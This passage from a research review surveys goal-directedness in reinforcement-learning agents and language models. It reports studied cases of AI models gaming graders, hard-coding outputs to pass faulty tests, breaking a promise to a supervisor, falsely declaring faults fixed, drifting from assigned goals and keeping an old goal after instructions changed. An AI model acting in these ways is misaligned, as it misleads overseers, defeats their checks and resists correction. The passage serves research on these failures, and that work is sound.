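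Turner makes the same point about a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is then processing information about rubbish, bins and the position of its arm, so the reward strengthens the processes that deal with these things. Later the robot may learn that the button causes the rewards. It could press the button itself, but the rewards would then train it to press buttons instead of clearing up rubbish. If it cares about clearing up rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone, much as a person may avoid a drug because it would be so enjoyable. Turner is again using the goal-preservation argument, this time to explain why a system would not seek reward.

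Turner and the researcher Quintin Pope developed these ideas into shard theory. A shard is a part of an agent's decision-making that past rewards have strengthened and that certain situations activate. Several shards can be active at once, each biasing the agent towards certain plans. The rubbish robot might have one shard that responds to cans on the floor and another that responds to people in its path. Its behaviour in an unfamiliar building would depend on which shards the surroundings activated. Shard theory predicts something like Carlsmith's messy goal-directedness and gives an account of how training produces it.

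### Why a general learner might seek reward

Turner argues that training favours seeking anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it favours seeking reward itself. If the rewarded object is the only red thing in sight, for example, training also favours seeking red things. Turner is responding to the objection that training favours whatever earns the most reward, and that nothing should earn more than a system that seeks reward directly.

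This reply works best for a system with a single task. Suppose developers train one model to solve mazes, write sonnets and check accounts. Cheese matters only in the mazes and rhyme only in the sonnets, but all three tasks have a grader, the process that assigns the reward. A habit of working out what the grader rewards would help with all of them. Turner accepts that such broad training could strengthen thinking about reward, though it would also keep strengthening the skills for each task.

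The training method may also matter. Turner's essay covers methods that adjust a policy directly, without learning a model of the environment. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Gwern's view is easiest to accept for a system that predicts the reward of each possible course of action and chooses the one with the highest prediction, since it seeks reward by design.

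Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that it can strengthen from the start. Turner has conceded this point, though he originally thought that a network would develop other aims before it had any concept of reward. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a system that reliably chooses reward over finishing its task when it can't have both.

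*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns of reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that assigns its reward. It treats this as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, which means learning a goal that looks correct in training but turns out to be wrong afterwards. On this view, a system's goal depends on how it extends what it learned to new situations. Researchers first studied goal misgeneralisation in small agents that play simple games.

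### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best-known uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generated many different levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a few. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

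Other games gave similar results. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. In another game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and collecting them had been at most an instrumental goal.

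It is harder to say what the CoinRun agent was trying to reach. It might have been heading for the wall at the end, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. It was therefore moving right without heading for any particular place. In the terms of Rosenblueth and colleagues, its behaviour had no final condition, just as the movement of a clock's hands has none. But unlike a clock, the agent got round obstacles in levels it had never seen, so it showed persistence and plasticity in moving right.

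The agent's training gives another reason to suspect that running right is a habit. It used an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. The actor went past the place that the critic rated highest, rather like a rat pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. But the comparison is imperfect because the critic only guides training and doesn't influence moves during play. The agent also could have learned that running right had become pointless only through more training, which would have changed the behaviour directly. It is therefore difficult to design a proper devaluation test for such an agent.

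Langosco and colleagues count behaviour as goal-directed if assuming that the agent is pursuing some reward predicts it better than assuming that the agent is following a fixed program. They tested this on paths through a small grid. When the goal had moved and the path led to its old position, the method gave a probability of more than 99.9 per cent that the path came from a goal-directed agent. For a path that got stuck after the starting point changed, the probability was about 7 per cent. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera propose a measure that is easier to compute, based on whether a policy is nearly optimal for many different reward functions. They too have tested their measure only in toy environments.

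Like Dennett's intentional stance, such measures can separate skilful behaviour from blundering, but they can't show whether the agent would look for another way to reach its goal if the old one stopped working. The experiments show that an agent's skills can carry over to new situations even when the intended goal does not. It seems safer to say that CoinRun agents learned a skilful habit of running right.

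More varied training greatly reduced the problem. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. The tiny network described above shows why a few such levels can matter so much. If the coin is on the left and the network happens to go left, the reward raises the coin weight and lowers the right weight, so the two are no longer tied. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin placed throughout the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent behaved correctly when it kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, even though it received no information about rewards there.

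A little variety in training doesn't always stop agents from relying on location. When Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within one corner of a maze, agents kept using the corner as a guide until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

### A maze network that sometimes wants the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, 2023) later looked inside one of these maze networks, which had been trained with the cheese always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes moved the mouse to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

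The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. Predictions based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, were right 82.4 per cent of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even among mazes where the cheese was the same number of steps away, although an efficient planner would consider only the steps. It looks as though seeing cheese nearby activates a tendency to approach it, as shard theory would predict, but the three distances leave many choices unexplained.

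About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids of numbers, each laid out like a rough map of the maze. In 11 of these grids, high values marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced those 11 grids with ones from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The researchers could also redirect the mouse by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in the grids. The mouse then often went to the corresponding spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese.

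The control was only partial. It worked best for places near the usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than the edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. It is also uncertain whether the edit changed a goal, since it may have changed only the network's information about where the cheese was, not its tendency to approach cheese. As Stalnaker's definition of desire implies, the same behaviour can come from a different aim or a different belief.

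A larger study tested whether such agents have orderly preferences. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 12 agents to find one object each, such as a red cross, and another 96 to find one object and then a different one. They then gave every agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between, including colours and shapes that had never appeared in training.

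The researchers call an agent's preferences coherent if one score for each object predicts which of two objects it will choose more often. This is looser than coherence in decision theory, since the agent may choose differently from one attempt to the next. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice for 89.7 per cent of the pairs kept aside for testing. The training had not required this much consistency, so the result supports the idea that learning can produce consistent preferences, though it does not show that the agents wanted what their trainers intended.

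An agent's first training also continued to affect its choices after later training. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which training raises an object's value until it reaches a fixed level, and the object's features share the increase. In a simplified version, the fixed level is 1 and every feature is equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross adds 0.5 to red and 0.5 to crosses. If the next goal is a red diamond, it already has a value of 0.5 because it is red, so training adds only 0.25 to red and 0.25 to diamonds.

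| Feature | After training on the red cross | After training on the red diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Cross | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0.25 |

The agent now values a red diamond at 1 and a red cross at 1.25, so it prefers the cross even though its latest training was about diamonds. The earlier value survived without any action by the agent, because learning the new task did not require removing it. In the real experiments, shapes affected choices more than colours did, and a version of the model that ignored the order of training performed almost as well, so the order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

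### Planning without a built-in planner

A maze agent can do well with fairly simple tendencies, but Sokoban requires more foresight. The player pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers built a network that played Sokoban very well with no explicit model of the game and no built-in search procedure. It also solved more levels when it had extra time before moving, which suggested it was planning.

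Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found direct evidence of planning in an agent trained on a box-pushing puzzle. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity, whether the agent would later push a box off each square and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

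To test whether these plans guided the agent's behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as one the agent would never take. When they did this in the network's last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 per cent of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random alterations of similar strength had the same effect in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of cases.

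Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the method that a network of the same type uses. Parts of its memory store the direction in which a box or the agent will move from each square, and learned connections extend a path one square at a time. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, so another route can develop. Clearing the stored values in the 59 parts that hold paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Clearing the other 37 parts reduced it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for a random 37 of the path-holding parts. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks.

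This is much stronger evidence of a goal than the CoinRun agent's run to the right. The Sokoban network compares ways of reaching an end and drops those that will not work. It learned to do this from rewards alone. Its plans concern boxes and targets, as we would expect from Turner's account. However, nobody has shown that the network would try to get boxes onto targets outside the puzzle.

### Strong players with strange weaknesses

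Go programs are a good test of whether very capable agents pursue a goal consistently, because their goal is clear and the best of them are far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that an opponent trained to exploit KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, reliably beat it. The opponent's most effective strategy was to lead KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then capture the group. A human expert learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

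Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training KataGo on the positions that had caused it trouble, training it against new attackers over nine rounds, and building a program with a different type of network. The defended programs learned to beat the attackers they had already faced, but newly trained attackers beat all three types. One of these attackers won 81 per cent of its games, though it was trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defended program. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, and human players could easily see how to answer them.

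KataGo's goal had not changed. It still chose the moves that its search rated most likely to win, but the ratings were badly wrong in these positions. An agent can therefore pursue a goal consistently and still fail to achieve it in unfamiliar situations.

### Language models that follow the grader

The small agents had no concept of reward, so experiments on them could not show whether a more general learner would seek it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether language models do. This is hard to test because a model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to do what its developers intend will behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

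The researchers therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs by training each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The documents described only these preferences and never how an AI had behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If each copy then wrote code in the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was following the grader.

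Researchers applied the test at four stages in the training of a version of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as reinforcement learning went on. Its choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed much less, so it had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

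In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it then needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on programming tasks by altering the tests. On one question of coding style, the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version that cheated shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the average shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the version that cheated. The invented documents did not mention this way of cheating, so the training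 seems to have taught the models something broader than how to alter tests.

There is also some evidence from newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 reasoned about graders more as training went on, even when it did not put this reasoning into words. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned.

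These results count against the idea that reward affects a model only from outside. They do not show that the models want reward in Turner's strict sense, because breaking the promise also finished the task. The method also cannot distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval as an end in itself from one that seeks it to serve another goal. The tendency was weaker or uncertain in some tasks. It could be a shard about graders that activates when a task looks like training.

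The evidence on how the tendency grows comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. The invented documents may also have had side effects. At the early stage, for example, both sets made the model break its promise less often than before, perhaps because they primed it towards honesty.

### How much of the rigid picture fits

The Sokoban networks and Go programs clearly have goals, because they choose actions based on the results they expect. The CoinRun agent may have learned only a skilful habit. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce goal-directed behaviour but does not guarantee it, and the goal may not be the one the developers intended.

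The agents do not use every available means of reaching their goals. Taufeeque and colleagues mention that the Sokoban network's success rate rises by 4.7 per cent if it sees the opening position ten times before it moves. The network often pauses on its own when it needs to plan, but evidently not as often as would help, whereas a rigid goal-seeker would take all the useful time available.

Some agents are much more consistent than others. Brown and Young's agents had fairly orderly preferences, even among objects they had never seen. However, the maze network switched between the cheese and the corner, and the language models' honesty depended on what they believed the grader rewarded.

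Old preferences can survive new training, but none of these experiments gave an agent the chance to foresee and prevent a change to its goal. The maze agents could not have done so because they had no representation of their own training. A language model that reasons about its grader comes closer to having that foresight, so the goal-preservation argument may apply to it even though it does not apply to the maze agents.

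## How fully and steadily language models pursue assigned goals

Engineers build a Go program around one goal, but people can give a language-model agent a new goal in writing, such as building the tallest possible tower or making the most profit for a fund. A rigid goal-seeker would use all its abilities to pursue the assigned goal and let nothing divert it. Researchers usually test separately whether an agent uses its full abilities and whether it keeps to its goal, because an agent can stick to a task for hours while doing it carelessly, or do excellent work towards something nobody asked for.

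### How much of its ability a model uses

If a model builds a low tower, it may be unable to judge the heights of the blocks, or it may be able to but take too little trouble over it. Its score on the task does not show which. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, has the same limitation. Everitt and colleagues therefore compare a model's result with the best result that its own abilities would allow:

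goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose that stacking two blocks at random gives an average height of 14 centimetres. Given how accurately a certain model can measure blocks, it should be able to reach 18, but it reaches only 16. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 14) / (18 − 14) = 0.5. A more accurate model might have reached 19, but that doesn't affect the score, so a model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow. A score below 0 means that the model did worse than chance, and a score above 1 means that the researchers underestimated its abilities.

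The tests take place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading is typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. Repeating the measurement helps because the errors tend to cancel out. For a block of 8 centimetres, a single reading is typically off by 0.8 centimetres and the average of 16 readings by only 0.2. There are four tasks:

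- **Information gathering:** Measure the blocks and build the highest possible tower from two of them.
- **Cognitive effort:** Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as nearly equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** Build those two towers move by move. One action in five goes wrong at random, and one status report in five comes with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- **Combined task:** Do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

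To estimate a model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested it on each part of a task separately. For information gathering, they asked it for the height of a single block and recorded its errors. A simulation then added errors sampled from these to the true heights of several blocks, picked the two that seemed tallest and recorded their true combined height. The average over 10,000 rounds was the result they would expect from a model that measured as well as it could. For the other tasks, they also tested how many arrangements a model could generate, how accurately it evaluated them, whether it chose the best and whether it could build one on request.

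The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash), OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) and Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Most made less than full use of their abilities. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to full use, but even they seemed to fall a little short on the two tasks that involved measuring, though that gap was small enough that it could be due to chance.

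The clearest shortfall was in measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when it needed the heights for a tower than when finding a height was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and went ahead, even though its output included a remark that it should probably measure them several times. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement. Everitt and colleagues found that the extra text in the larger tasks did not explain the drop in performance.

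Encouragement made a modest difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better at information gathering when instructed to "really go for it", and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, especially with five blocks. But encouragement did not bring it up to the level its abilities allowed. The models also ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness across the four tasks. In another test, where a tower collapsed once it reached a certain height, the models' readiness to start again matched this order except among the Gemini models. Goal-directedness therefore seems to be a fairly stable trait of a model, at least in these block tasks.

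A model with a low score may still have goals. The formula covers only the goal in the instructions, and developers may also have trained the model to keep its answers short and finish promptly. Similarly, someone who measures an alcove only once before cutting a shelf may know that two measurements would be better but also want to finish by dinner.

The forum post *GDM paper* objects that the best models had nearly reached the top of the scale. Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored over 95 per cent and even GPT-4 scored over 70, so the test can't show whether later models are more goal-directed. This seems right, and the obvious remedy would be harder tasks, but the method works only if a task divides cleanly into parts and the results on the parts predict the result on the whole. Stacking blocks meets these conditions, but negotiating a lease hardly does. The model must also understand how the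 parts fit together. The tested models nearly always did, though in three of the tasks they needed a reminder that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best.

Reviews of newer models describe similar lapses but separate ability from its use less carefully. *AgentLens* (2026) compares coding agents through written reviews of their work. GPT-5.5 was better at following the required steps, while Claude Opus 4.7 better preserved the purpose of the task. The reviewers more often marked GPT-5.5 down for incomplete checks, or for declaring a fault fixed without having reproduced it. Anthropic gives five examples in which Claude Opus 4.8 fell short of human researchers, and labels two of them "Cheap verification skipped". If a check takes little effort, the model could probably have done it, so these two lapses look more like a failure to use an ability than a lack of it.

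### Looking for the goal inside the model

A wrong move can also come from a false belief. Arghal and colleagues tried to identify such cases by comparing an agent's moves with information decoded from its internal states. The agent, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, received the whole grid as text, up to 15 by 15 squares, and had to find its way around walls to a marked square.

The agent made more wrong moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating a grid, mirroring it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, which suggests that the agent was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong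 moves took it towards the key. The small maze agents that collected more keys than they could use had learned to do so from rewards. GPT-OSS-20B may instead have learned from its training text that keys in games usually matter.

Next, the researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the agent's internal activity just before it began to reason. The reconstruction labelled about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. It showed the walls only vaguely, but placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the reconstructed one. If the reconstruction shows what the agent believed, more than half of its mistakes were sensible steps towards the goal on an inaccurate map. In the densest mazes, only 37.4 per cent of the wrong moves were right on the reconstructed grid.

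It is uncertain how much the agent relies on this map. Some of the matches may be accidental, since a move that is wrong on one map can easily be right on another. Overall, the real grid accounted for the agent's moves somewhat better than the reconstruction did. When the researchers altered the network's internal activity to represent the agent or the goal in a different place, the agent's behaviour changed only if they altered every layer at once. They could also decode some of the agent's plans. Their decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from the activity before reasoning and 66.5 per cent from the activity afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, but it rarely got five moves in a row right.

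Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found stronger evidence of an internal goal that controls behaviour. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming, lists of two to four small jobs, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome, and had it write code for each in turn. They focused on the model's attention heads, the parts of the network that fetch information from earlier text. In 122 of these heads, they found activity that represented the next job before the model had written any code for it. From this activity, they could identify the job about 60 per cent of the time at the end of the preceding line, and more than 90 per cent after the indentation of the new one.

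The researchers then copied this activity into a run where the model was writing in another programming language. The model usually wrote code for the same job in that language, so the activity represented what to do but not how to do it. This is the kind of plasticity Nagel described. Persistence was more doubtful, since models of this size did not reliably overcome obstacles the researchers put in their way.

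According to Sen Sharma and colleagues, the model kept going back to the instructions, comparing them with the code so far and working out what remained, rather than carrying its goal forward from one word to the next. When the researchers changed what 250 of the attention heads read from the instructions, the model switched to a job from a different list about 94 per cent of the time. If other models work the same way, whether a model keeps to its goal depends on the text in its context. Losing the instructions, or adding text that competes with them, could change what the model pursues without changing its weights.

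### A fund manager under pressure

Goal drift is an agent's departure, over time, from its assigned goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it by putting four models in charge of investments at an invented firm, Apex Capital. The system prompt, which contains the standing instructions for a conversation, told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. Every stock served one of these goals at the expense of the other. In each simulated quarter, the agent saw new prices and could buy and sell.

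Emails and news articles meanwhile pressed for the opposite goal, though they never ordered the agent to switch. An agent that was supposed to reduce emissions might hear from a pension fund that needed better returns. If it gave way, it then read articles praising the new strategy. The researchers calculated drift as

share of the budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

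If an agent invests 80 per cent of its budget in line with the goal when left alone and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift is 0.2.

All four models drifted when the system prompt only stated the goal. After 30 quarters, drift from the profit goal ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and drift from the emissions goal from 0.25 to 0.37. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted further from the profit goal than Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions completely. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of a loose instruction. If owners told a human manager to make money, she might also assume they wanted her to listen to their other concerns.

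In a harder test, the agents first had to pursue profit for up to 64 quarters as a means to reducing emissions later, then notice that this phase was over, sell the polluting stocks and buy clean ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. But in the hardest version, which combined the longest first phase with pressure to keep pursuing profit, it left many polluting stocks unsold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters. All four models were worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

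Arike and colleagues tested simpler explanations for the drift than profit having turned from an instrumental goal into a final one. Most of the drift disappeared when they replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they kept the portfolio but erased the conversation, drift no longer increased with the length of the first phase. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with nonsense, agents failed at the task more often as the nonsense grew longer.

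The models seem to have continued the pattern of their own past behaviour. Arike and colleagues call the evidence for this only suggestive, because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, the drift was more like the habitual lever-pressing of heavily trained rats than a change of mind, although the habit formed within one conversation and ended with it.

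### Taking over another agent's record

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models. They scored each quarter's portfolio separately, so that an agent could recover:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) / total budget

If an agent with a budget of 100 puts 60 into stocks that serve its goal and 40 into stocks that serve the opposite goal, its drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × (60 − 40) / 100 = 0.4. Drift ranges from 0, when the agent invests everything in line with its goal, to 1, when it invests everything against it.

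GPT-4o mini drifted again. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift in 30 quarters of pressure. Menon and colleagues then gave these models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and let them continue it for ten more quarters, with the original goal still in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally increased it. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before they act usually named the right goal but struggled to follow it. Only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal.

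When the inherited record also included a long first phase with a different goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Most of the others again identified the right goal and put each quarter's new money into the right stocks. But they didn't sell the old ones, although their instructions were to use the whole budget. In the earlier tests by Arike and colleagues, models that drifted more in their investments were also more likely to misstate their goal at the end. The newer models show that an agent can state its goal correctly and still not carry it out.

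The wording of the prompt was again part of the problem. GPT-5 mini drifted when the prompt left out the requirement to reinvest existing holdings, and stopped drifting when Menon and colleagues restored it. But wording does not explain why some models kept their old goal when the researchers rewrote the system prompt halfway through a run, replacing profit with low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently went on maximising profit. Both had shown almost no drift under pressure, perhaps partly because their own record already pointed towards the assigned goal. The same tendency to continue a record can make an agent look committed to its goal, easily diverted from it or unwilling to change it, depending on what the record contains.

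Menon and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated emergency room. The agents had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages from the administration and the deaths of critical patients put pressure on them to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models largely followed the insurance rule. They also recovered from GPT-4o mini's record much better than in the trading test, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

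A low drift score is hardly reassuring in this case, since a nurse would have good reason to abandon such a rule as patients died. Menon and colleagues warn that agents which resist drift may also resist correction. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators still have no standard criterion for goal drift. It is hard to tell an agent that has misread its orders from one that has sensibly changed its priorities in response to new intelligence.

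### Competing values, vague orders and lost instructions

Some departures from a goal come from values that a model learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another. One rule was to skip a security check to save time, and the opposite rule was always to perform it. The code contained comments opposing whichever rule was in force, sometimes written as friendly advice and sometimes as a warning from auditors.

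GPT-5 mini broke the rule about saving time more and more often, and by the ninth request it did so in all ten runs. It showed no such drift away from the security rule. Both GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 came to break a rule to pass on users' personal data without anonymising it, but they hardly ever broke the opposite rule. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted less in general, and its drift under pressure was mainly away from privacy.

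The agents drifted more in one direction than the other, which suggests that they were weighing the assigned rule against values of their own, and that the comments influenced which one they followed. Agents that had merely lost track of their instructions should have drifted about equally in both directions. Arike and colleagues had similarly noticed that emails appealing to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty influenced their agents more than blunt demands did. An agent can therefore drift from its assigned goal while acting quite steadily on another value. This is risky even when the value is a good one, because anyone who can edit the code could invent a security concern to stop an agent from following a legitimate order. Saebo and colleagues tested only three pairs of values, in small programs with somewhat artificial rules.

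Vague instructions also make drift more likely. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent selected and emailed contacts while a series of messages put pressure on it. It contacted people outside the authorised group in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions specified the purpose of the work, and in 13 of 15 when the purpose was vague. Even with a specified purpose, the agent left an authorised restriction out of at least one search in every run. Counting only the emails would have missed most of these lapses.

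On long tasks, an agent can lose its instructions altogether. Its history eventually grows longer than the model can take in, so developers often have a model replace the history with a summary. *Governance Decay* (2026) found, across seven model families, that these summaries can leave out a standing rule. Agents that had reliably refused a forbidden action while the rule was in view then carried it out. We would expect this if a model keeps rereading its goal, as Qwen-2.5-Coder did. The rule may have mattered to the agents as much as before, even though they broke it once they could no longer read it.

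One possible remedy is to store the agent's plan outside the model. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, built a game-playing agent in which ordinary program code stored and enforced the plan. The agent never abandoned its plan with this store in place, but without it, the agent departed at essentially every step from the plan the full system would have made. These results come from one game and a handful of runs, and no version of the agent completed a level.

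The trading experiments cover no model newer than GPT-5.1. For late 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes how the company's models respond to changes of direction. Earlier models sometimes mistook a user's mid-task correction for a new goal and lost track of the original request. OpenAI describes Astra as better at changing course when asked without dropping the wider task. This is the developer's own assessment and is not comparable to a drift score, but it usefully describes the agent users want, one that remembers its goal without pursuing it rigidly.

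### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams also read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines how this affects whether they obey a rule. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test. For example, a program should add two numbers, but the test expects 2 + 2 to give 5, so a correct program fails. The agent could honestly submit the correct program anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by adding a special case that returns 5 for those two numbers, which the instructions expressly forbade.

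Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. When it contained a cheat with the label "accepted", 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
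|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The high starting figure for gpt-5.6-luna is probably due to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In a separate experiment, this sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat, although they had no example to copy. When team agents had an empty record and instructions without this sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

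Vaid considers whether the accepted cheat acts as permission or simply shows agents a method that works. The effect of the single sentence supports the permission explanation, since the sentence gave no method. So does an experiment in which copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But 68 per cent is still a high copying rate for a cheat that the record condemned, which suggests that the example itself also matters. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 per cent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

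The influence mostly stayed within the conversation where it arose. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then received a new problem with an empty record cheated 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The tendency to cheat, like the drift in the trading test, depended heavily on the earlier text.

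Vaid also placed one cheat among 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours without labels. The share of cheats rose from 11 per cent in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share stayed at 12 per cent. In the smaller teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 per cent after the same warning about a cheat that had already been accepted.

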